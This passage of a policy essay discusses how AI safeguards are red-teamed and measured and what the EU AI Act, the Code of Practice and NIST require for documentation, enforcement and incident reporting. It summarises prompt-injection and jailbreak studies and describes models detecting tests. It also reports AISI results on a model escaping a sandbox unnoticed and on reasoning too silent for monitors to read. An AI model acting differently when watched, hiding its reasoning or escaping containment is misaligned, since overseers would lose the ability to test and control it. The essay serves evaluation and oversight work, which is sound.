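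*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and usually also leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, but even a 0.5% success rate gives attackers a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

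The design made the comparison between models fairer. The organisers gave the models random names for each participant, so participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people. But the organisers couldn't make the attempts independent. Participants switched freely between models and scenarios and carried successful strategies from one model to another. They also differed widely in experience, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

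Successes nevertheless accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model. This may mean that the attackers didn't learn much, or the total may hide learning by individuals, who could move on to a new scenario once they had solved an old one. Dziemian and colleagues also removed exact duplicates, so nobody could increase the count by resubmitting a successful prompt.

The paper describes its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less, so the figures probably overstate how often these participants would succeed in real conditions. But the bound doesn't account for differences in skill, so a more capable group could still do better.

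### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, typically after testing them against a fixed set of known attacks or an automated attack not designed for the specific defence.

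Nasr and colleagues adapted their automated attacks to each defence and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. For one defence, it rose from a reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the automated scoring.

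The earlier figures correctly described how the defences handled a list of old attacks, but the developers had used them as evidence about attacks in general. Carlini and Wagner, and later Tramèr and co-workers, showed that researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers.

On a selected set of scenarios, one of the automated methods succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best result from hundreds of people. The comparison dates from 2025, and automated attackers may have improved since then.

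The study covers only part of what a company needs to know before a release. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They also tested each defence separately, following its original evaluation procedure, so they warn against using the results to rank the defences. A filter that fails against a well-equipped research team may still stop someone who copies a prompt from an internet forum. The researchers accept that filters are useful against such simple attacks, although combining several filters did not stop the team's own attacks.

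### Measuring the effort in hours

Some testers report how long it takes to defeat a safeguard instead of the share of attempts that succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic did this for classifiers, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic ran the trial as a bug bounty with HackerOne, a company that organises payments to outsiders who find security flaws.

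The participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a range of forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the system was built, which made the test harder for the classifiers, and used a language model to grade the answers. The paper reports that the classifiers defended against universal jailbreaks over an estimated 4,720 hours of red-teaming. Anthropic had to infer that total partly from a survey of participants, so the estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

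The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, and every hour is equally likely to produce one, the 95% upper bound on the rate of discovery is about one per 1,600 hours. Using the lower end of Anthropic's estimate of testing hours, the bound is one per 1,100 hours. A thousand people working at the same time could put in 1,100 hours in a little over an hour.

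Hours, like attempts, are not interchangeable, though. AISI reports in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that some safeguards had become much harder to defeat. The expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the increase was from minutes to several hours.

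AISI's figure of several hours and Anthropic's of 4,720 don't necessarily conflict. AISI measured how long its own experts took to succeed, while Anthropic added up the time of a large group with varying skill. The systems and the definitions of success also differed. A developer that advertises "thousands of hours of red-teaming" therefore needs to say who did the testing, since one experienced specialist may achieve more in a few hours than many beginners in a much longer time.

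The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Strong results on biological questions are therefore poor evidence that the same model will resist requests for help with fraud. Davies attributed the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. Results from both Gray Swan competitions support this, because a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack.

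Figures like these describe the danger from people who have to find their own way in, not from those who copy a published jailbreak.

### The criticism that red-teaming has no agreed scope

A statement that a company "red-teamed" its model carries little information, because so much depends on the testers and the set-up. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made this criticism early, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), after comparing six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. The organisers had tested different things for different purposes, using specialists, crowds or other language models. Some ran a single round, while others used the first results to decide what to examine next.

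Some evaluators with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so they might never have tested more complicated ones. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to the release of its full collection of attacks, 38,961 in total. Feffer and colleagues relied on public reports, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed, but regulators and customers could not have learned about that work from the same reports either.

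Feffer and colleagues objected to treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk, not to red-teaming itself. They said that treating it this way came close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They wrote when governments had just begun to include red-teaming in policy, and the evidence has since improved. Reports on the competitions and the classifier trial give far more detail about participants, tasks and scoring than was given for most of the exercises Feffer and colleagues examined.

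*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that companies still focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. In the armed forces and in cybersecurity, a red team questions whether a whole plan or system suits its purpose. For a hospital chatbot, a red team might ask whether nurses would notice a wrong answer, which a list of successful jailbreaks wouldn't show.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own work, acknowledges the scepticism about red-teaming and responds with a common scheme for describing threats. It also favours attacking complete products over testing the model alone. The scheme should make Microsoft's exercises easier to compare with one another, but a customer choosing between Microsoft and a competitor would need both companies to use it.

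### Making results comparable

One reply to Feffer and colleagues is that red-teaming doesn't need a single agreed definition as long as testers fix the budget, repeat the test and bring in outsiders. The question bank Feffer and colleagues proposed already covers much of what testers would need to record, including which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, what threat the exercise was about, how much time and computing power they had, and whether someone else could reproduce the exercise.

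Suppose an outside team spends up to 200 hours attacking each of two chatbots, A and B, with the same access, questions and grading. It breaks A after 12 hours and fails to break B. This is good evidence that A has weaker safeguards against that team. The conclusion doesn't depend on the independence assumption, because it doesn't require calculating a probability for all future attackers. The order of the tests could still affect the result, since the team would bring what it learned from the first test to the second, so it would be better to use several teams and vary the order.

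Interpreting a null result requires the same information. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. To compare this with a similar statement from another developer, a reader would need to know who searched, for how long, and what each company counts as "critical".

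Repeating a test shows whether safeguards are improving if the test stays the same. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which evaluates the successors to Anthropic's classifiers, largely reuses the earlier red-teaming procedure but has eight target questions instead of ten, which may make it easier to find a strategy that works on all of them. To measure red-teaming effort, the developers count queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This excludes people who joined the programme for other reasons, but it could also exclude an attacker skilled enough to avoid most refusals.

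Keeping a test the same also lets developers train their models on the known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly competitions with new scenarios and current models. This avoids the problem but makes it harder to tell whether a change in the success rate comes from the models or the scenarios. The organisers of the 2025 competition intended to keep their collection of attacks private and update it regularly. A practical compromise would be to repeat a secret set of old tasks and add new ones each time.

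External testers make it harder for a developer to choose weak attackers or a lenient judge. In the 2025 competition, AISI's experts could review disputed decisions by the automated judges. Dziemian and colleagues gave their full dataset to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that people outside the companies could study the successful attacks. But outside testers need time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and rising computing costs are straining the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models. A fixed budget of 200 hours is of little use if the developer releases the model before the agreed time is over.

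These measures address the complaint about comparability, but they don't make the test complete. If all the testers overlook the same kind of attack, their results may be consistent and reproducible but still wrong about how safe the model is.

### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption is becoming less reliable because advanced models often detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects these signs, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

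AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) discusses tests that the institute carries out before developers release their models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model could have considered this possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't measure how often it would have acted differently if it hadn't considered it.

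The effect could be large. Suppose a model never helps with a harmful request when it suspects a test, but helps 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, testers will see it help in 0.2% of all trials. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, it will help with 4.5% of harmful requests there, more than 20 times the rate in testing.

Suspicion would also weaken the statistical bound. Of 3,000 unsuccessful attempts, only 120 would come from trials in which the model behaved as it does when it suspects nothing. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate under those conditions would be about 2.5%, not 0.1%. Making the trials more realistic could lower this bound much faster than running more trials of the same kind.

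Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness differently, using tools that examine a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the results. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier Claude models, the share was between 32% and 36%. These figures and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things, since a model can consider that it is being tested without this affecting its choices.

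According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Readers need this information to correct the test results. Noticing every test would cause no difficulty if the model behaved the same anyway, but even rare noticing might if the model then changed its behaviour completely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

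Testers can check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs that it suspects a test, but this method may be becoming less useful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much silently might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

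The same news report describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 16% figure is the better guide if the model would refuse just as often in real use. If it sometimes refused because it suspected a test, the real figure could be closer to 45%.

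Evaluation awareness affects some adversarial tests more than others. A simple input filter that scores each prompt for dangerous content should give the same prompt the same score whether a tester or a criminal sends it. A model's refusals are more likely to change when the model detects a test, especially in staged scenarios. The Code's elicitation rules already cover models that deliberately underperform because they detect a test, but safeguard tests also need to cover models that refuse more often for the same reason. Testers could compare refusal rates in staged scenarios with those on real requests of the same kind, and treat a much higher rate in the staged scenarios as a warning that those results are too favourable.

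## What must be documented about mitigations, and who checks it?

Signatories of the Code of Practice must explain to the AI Office in writing why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they tested its safeguards. They don't need the AI Office's approval before release, but afterwards it can ask questions and test the model itself, and the Commission can fine the company or have the model withdrawn. The Profile suggests keeping records, but companies don't have to show them to anyone outside.

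### The Model Report as an argument

Commitment 7 of the Code's safety chapter, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, requires a Signatory to write a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the Signatory must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it used, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

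The hypothetical developer whose model could help people produce a dangerous pathogen might argue in its report that novices using the protected model do no better than novices using only the internet. It might add that outside experts needed 300 hours to find a strategy that reliably gets dangerous answers. As a safety margin, the developer assumes that real attackers would need only 100 hours, and it has evidence that its monitoring usually closes attackers' accounts within ten hours. The justification would fail if someone published a working jailbreak, if attackers found a way to open accounts in bulk, or if the developer started letting customers fine-tune the model.

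These conditions limit the claim, much as the radius does in Cohen's certificate. But the radius comes from a theorem, while the Signatory writes its own list of conditions and may overlook something. The Code also doesn't require the conditions to be measurable. "If our safeguards become much less effective" would be a valid entry, although people could disagree about whether it had happened. "If a public prompt gets detailed answers to three of our ten test questions" would be far more useful to both the company and the AI Office.

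The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith and the Signatory immediately provides an interim report. The interim report needs to contain only the justification for releasing the model and any information about wider changes in the risk landscape. People may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives the full test results.

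### Evidence about the safeguards

The test results belong under Measure 7.3. Signatories must compare the systemic risks when mitigations are in place with the risks from the fully elicited model, meaning one whose full abilities testers have tried to bring out. The comparison shows how much the argument depends on the safeguards, and so how closely a reader should examine the jailbreak tests. But it can be crude, because risk estimates can be given in words instead of numbers. One safeguard might halve the probability of harm and another might reduce it by 99%, yet both might move the risk from "high" to "moderate".

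The Model Report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, the Signatory describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and where applicable compares the scores with those of humans. It must state what access and other resources its own testers and any external evaluators had. The Code does not define a standard attacker, and this disclosure partly makes up for that. A company can still test against a weak attacker, but it has to tell the AI Office about the limits, for example that its testers had two days and only the public interface.

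Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five transcripts are enough to see whether the questions were realistic and the grading makes sense, but too few to check a success rate. If 2% of attacks succeed, five random transcripts have only about a 10% chance of including a success, and raising that chance to 95% would take 149 transcripts. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample. Signatories must also include, without being asked, any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. If one attack in 3,000 revealed a way past every filter, the random sample would almost certainly miss it, but the report would still have to include it.

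For every safety mitigation, the Signatory must explain how the mitigation meets Measure 5.1, including why it is "sufficiently robust", and describe its limitations. A filter, for example, might often miss harmful answers in some languages. The Code gives the example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to identify later. Measure 7.5 also requires information about wider developments, such as a model's written reasoning becoming less legible to humans, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading it.

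The company doesn't control all of the evidence. It must attach available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, but doesn't have to endorse them. If it used no external evaluators, it must justify that. It can also arrange for evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which would help if an evaluator thought the access was too limited to find serious failures.

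### Updates, records and public summaries

A Signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for release. The Code gives several examples:

- One of the conditions that the Signatory listed has occurred.
- The model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further training or new tools.
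- The model's use has changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Researchers have developed much better evaluation methods, or new evidence suggests that the assessment was wrong.

The mention of similar models means that a failure at a competitor may oblige a company to reconsider its own safeguards.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must complete the new risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define in days. The company must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

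A Signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update for a model if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what its setting lets it do) haven't changed, if the Signatory will put a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. The first exception doesn't fit safeguards well, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. A new jailbreak could still require an update under the general rule, but only if the Signatory has reasonable grounds to think the jailbreak undermines the original argument.

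Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. They must also track important decisions and be able to justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. If a safeguard failed in 2029, investigators could look up what the developer knew about it in 2026.

The public sees much less. Under Measure 10.2, Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would make the mitigations less effective, and they don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. It is sensible to leave out a working jailbreak prompt, but the same reasoning hardly applies to the number of attempts or the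 hours testers spent, which would help readers judge a result without helping an attacker much.

### What Annex XI requires

The Code's reporting rules don't bind a provider that hasn't signed it, such as Meta. But the Act itself requires technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, and Annex XI lists the contents. Section 2 of the annex, which Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces, applies to models with systemic risk. Providers must describe their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. "Where applicable", they must also describe in detail their measures for internal or external adversarial testing, and any adaptations of the model, including alignment and fine-tuning.

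A provider would have only a weak argument for describing how it organised its red-teaming and leaving out the results. The annex requires a description of the *measures* behind adversarial testing and mentions results only in connection with evaluations, but Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation and requires providers to document it. The annex's phrase "where applicable" is puzzling because adversarial testing is compulsory for these models, but it may reflect the choice between internal and external testers.

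artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires the documentation to contain at least the listed information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The provider must give it to the AI Office on request, whereas Signatories deliver their Model Reports without being asked. Annex XI has no equivalent of the safety margin, the conditions for failure or the five random samples. A non-signatory could include them anyway, and probably should if it wants to persuade the Commission that its own method of compliance is adequate.

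### The Profile's records

Four of the Profile's suggested actions cover some of the same ground:

| Subject | Suggested action in the Profile | Closest requirement in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | MG-1.3-001: document trade-offs, the decision process and relevant results for risks within the organisation's tolerance | Justify the release, including the safety margin and the conditions for failure |
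| Gaps in measurement | MS-1.1-009: document risks that nobody can measure quantitatively, and explain why | Explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model |
| Quality of metrics | MS-2.13-001: model the measurement error of each pre-deployment metric | Describe the scoring and provide sample transcripts |
| Instructions to testers | MS-2.8-002: document what red-teamers and human annotators were told to do | Describe how the evaluation was conducted and what resources the testers had |

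The Profile is more specific on two of these points. A red team told to "find anything harmful" may spend its time on insults, while one told to obtain a complete recipe for a toxin may never notice them. Without the red team's instructions, a reader can't tell which harms "no serious failures" covers. MS-1.1-009 would also be useful for jailbreaks. A company can't measure its exposure to attacks that nobody has invented, but it can record that exposure as an unmeasured risk so that readers don't assume a low success rate covers every attack.

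No authority checks this documentation. A company can keep excellent records or none, and outsiders may never find out which unless a customer or a court asks for them. Employees might be franker about a weak filter in a private file than in a report to a regulator, but only the company benefits from that frankness. The Profile also doesn't require an organisation to reconsider its release decision when the reasons for it no longer hold.

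### What published reports disclose

Developers often publish information about safeguard tests in system cards, which are not necessarily summaries of the Model Reports that the AI Office receives. For example, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1. Readers can't tell from that statement alone how hard the testers searched or how many less serious jailbreaks they found. A Model Report must describe the testers' resources and the scoring behind such a statement, and include samples of the tests.

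Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos 5.2 have a different gap, which cheema criticised. They include the 43% figure for evaluation awareness but little about how that awareness affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing an unflattering figure it could have withheld. The AI Office may have seen more than the public, since Signatories must give it an unredacted Model Report, except where national security law requires redactions.

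### Powers to request, test and fine

Employees of the company that wrote a Model Report are the first to check it. Under Commitment 8, Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for assuring the board that the process works. One way to satisfy this is to put an executive who doesn't run research or products in charge of monitoring. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret these rules and includes a detailed checklist.

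The AI Office supervises providers from outside the company, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough.

| Article | What the Commission or AI Office can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
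| 91 | Request documentation and other information | It needs the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with independent experts if it wishes | The information under Article 91 is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request mitigations, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigations also require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
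| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules, or failed to cooperate, intentionally or through negligence |

A formal request from the European Commission under Article 91 of the AI Act must state what information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a company's Model Report overstates how well a filter works, the AI Office may dispute the claim, but a company that repeats the claim in reply to a formal request could be fined for that alone.

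The power to evaluate matters most for robustness because the AI Office could use it to run its own jailbreak tests. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request access through an API or other technical means, after consulting the AI Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the AI Office to obtain the model's weights, the ability to change the model's state during a conversation, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Office could therefore compare the public version with one that has no filters, or try a fine-tuning attack.

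The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise a provider could watch which attacks the testers tried and block those specifically. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This helps keep the evaluation independent but could exclude some of the most experienced red-teamers, who often work for the developers.

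Point (a) of the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, doesn't mention Article 55. If the AI Office finds a provider's red-teaming inadequate but has no evidence yet that the model is dangerous, it apparently can't use point (a) to demand better tests. It could evaluate the model and request mitigations if the results were serious enough, or negotiate commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission could also fine the provider for breaching Article 55, since the European Commission's *Article 101* covers infringements of the Act in general.

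For a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum fine would be EUR 600 million. The Commission must take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount, and must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to act sooner and temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

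### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used these powers in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv about requests sent that week in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, reports that the Commission announced them on 1 September, but this was a later public confirmation.

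Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to Euractiv, that figure refers to questions about copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers. A company that received no request may therefore have answered the same questions earlier, so the lack of a request doesn't show that the AI Office was satisfied.

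On safety, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The questions about evaluators and monitoring closely match the Code, and the answers could show whether a company's Model Report describes what it actually does.

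None of these public accounts mentions attack success rates or a minimum standard for jailbreak tests. The letters themselves may go further, but Virkkunen described a check on whether companies have proper processes. This is a reasonable place to start, since an evaluator without adequate access can't produce a useful success rate. But it leaves open how the AI Office will decide whether a safeguard is "sufficiently robust".

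The requests also put limited pressure on companies. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine. The Commission took a tougher tone in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

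By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after safety incidents at both companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the questions covered changes to the companies' risk assessments and safety practices, and signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An updated Model Report should cover these matters. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation or an Article 101 fine.

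### Whether the AI Office can verify the reports

Wide legal powers are of limited use without staff who can read the reports critically and repeat the tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget appear inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It campaigns for strict enforcement, so its estimate isn't neutral, but to check a single claim about jailbreaks, the AI Office would need specialists in both the attack and the harm, and possibly weeks of access to the model.

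In a related open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, Pour Demain and other organisations complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about evaluation results. The Model Report makes such claims easier to verify than a bare assurance would, because it contains methods and transcripts. But the provider still selects the scenarios, runs most of the tests and writes the explanation.

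The AI Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. Companies that build on a model can report suspected infringements by its provider, and people who work with providers can use a secure whistleblower tool. The AI Office may learn most quickly from a whistleblower that a provider left a successful attack out of its report, because a random sample of five transcripts probably wouldn't reveal it.

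## What happens when a safeguard fails after release?

If a safeguard fails and serious harm follows, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report the incident to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report. If no harm follows, the developer may have to reassess the model but doesn't have to file an incident report. The Profile suggests keeping records of both kinds of failure but doesn't create a duty to report either.

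### Why detection matters

Testing can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried, so a provider also needs to notice the attacks its testers missed and stop them before they do much damage.

Suppose people use a new jailbreak 50 times a day, and the provider's monitoring has an independent 2% chance of detecting each use. After 150 uses, or three days, there is about a 5% chance that it has missed them all. If the monitoring has a 0.2% chance of detecting each use, it takes about 1,500 uses, or 30 days, for that chance to fall to 5%. If a fix then takes two more days, the jailbreak will have worked about 250 times in the first case and 1,600 times in the second.

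In practice the uses may not be independent. A disguise that gets a request past the input filter may also hide it from the monitoring, in which case more uses won't make detection much more likely.

Quick detection is most useful when harm grows with each use, as with fraud. It is less useful against someone who needs only a few dozen good answers to build a weapon and may get them before anyone notices. It also helps little once people have downloaded a model's weights.

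### Incident handling in the Profile

The Profile's suggested actions cover an incident from the first record to the final review. Under GV-4.3-002, an organisation decides what every incident report must contain. NIST's examples include an ID, the reporter, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. They omit the input that caused the failure and the safeguard that should have stopped it. Engineers would need both to reproduce a jailbreak, so an organisation that collects only the listed items may not find the cause.

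In MG-4.3-002, NIST suggests recording errors, near misses (events that could have become serious incidents but didn't) and negative impacts. NIST tags this action, but not the six main testing actions, for confabulation, so wrong answers to ordinary users belong in these records even if no red team looked for them.

NIST suggests setting specific criteria for switching a system off and reviewing them regularly (MG-2.4-004). When an incident meets the criteria, staff escalate it to whoever has authority over risk in the organisation (MG-2.4-002). They also follow procedures for fixing the problem and give stakeholders a timeline (MG-2.4-003). A bank might decide in advance to take its chatbot offline if a public prompt reveals another customer's data even once. Without such a rule, managers would have to decide while customers were complaining. NIST leaves each organisation to choose its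 criteria according to its risk tolerance.

Many organisations use a model they can't repair themselves. The NIST Generative AI Profile therefore suggests that response plans include contact details for other companies in the supply chain (MG-2.3-001). It also suggests that contracts require vendors to give notice of serious incidents (GV-6.2-007); without such a clause, a hospital might learn about a jailbreak from the news.

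MG-4.2-002 suggests a post-mortem after an incident to find the root causes and prevent a repeat. MG-4.3-001 adds an after-action assessment of whether people followed the response plan and whether it worked. An organisation needs both, because it may fix a filter without finding out why a warning went unread for a week. GV-1.5-002 suggests using such reviews to update the response process.

NIST wrote in 2024 that "formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents". Public databases existed, but their operators decided case by case what to include, and some relied on media coverage. The profile's action MG-4.3-003 therefore relies on other laws, such as the rules on reporting health data breaches and autonomous vehicle crashes. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require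 reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### What the Act counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures.

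Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

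A successful jailbreak is therefore not a serious incident in itself. Even a break-in to a company's systems isn't clearly one, because the list has no category for cybersecurity breaches. If the attackers steal personal data, the breach may qualify under the fundamental rights category. If they damage systems that the company restores within a day, someone has to decide whether the harm to property was "serious". DLA Piper reports that industry has criticised the definition for its vague and undefined terms.

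NIST's definition of an AI incident is broader. It includes disruption of critical infrastructure that is neither serious nor irreversible, violations of intellectual property rights and harm to communities. It expressly covers harm from developing an AI system as well as from using it.

The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on incident reporting in September 2025, but it covers only high-risk systems under Article 73. For general-purpose models, the Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code, which contains most of the detail on reporting.

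### The Code's deadlines

The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

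The reporting deadline is five days longer for a death than for a data breach, which may look odd. This may be because attackers might still be inside other networks, so an earlier warning could prevent further harm.

Signatories must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that their model played a part, and the deadlines run from the day they become aware of its involvement. A company with poor monitoring might therefore gain time by learning about the harm late. Measure 9.1 limits this advantage by requiring Signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. Signatories must also tell users and companies that build on the model how to report incidents to the Signatory or to the authorities.

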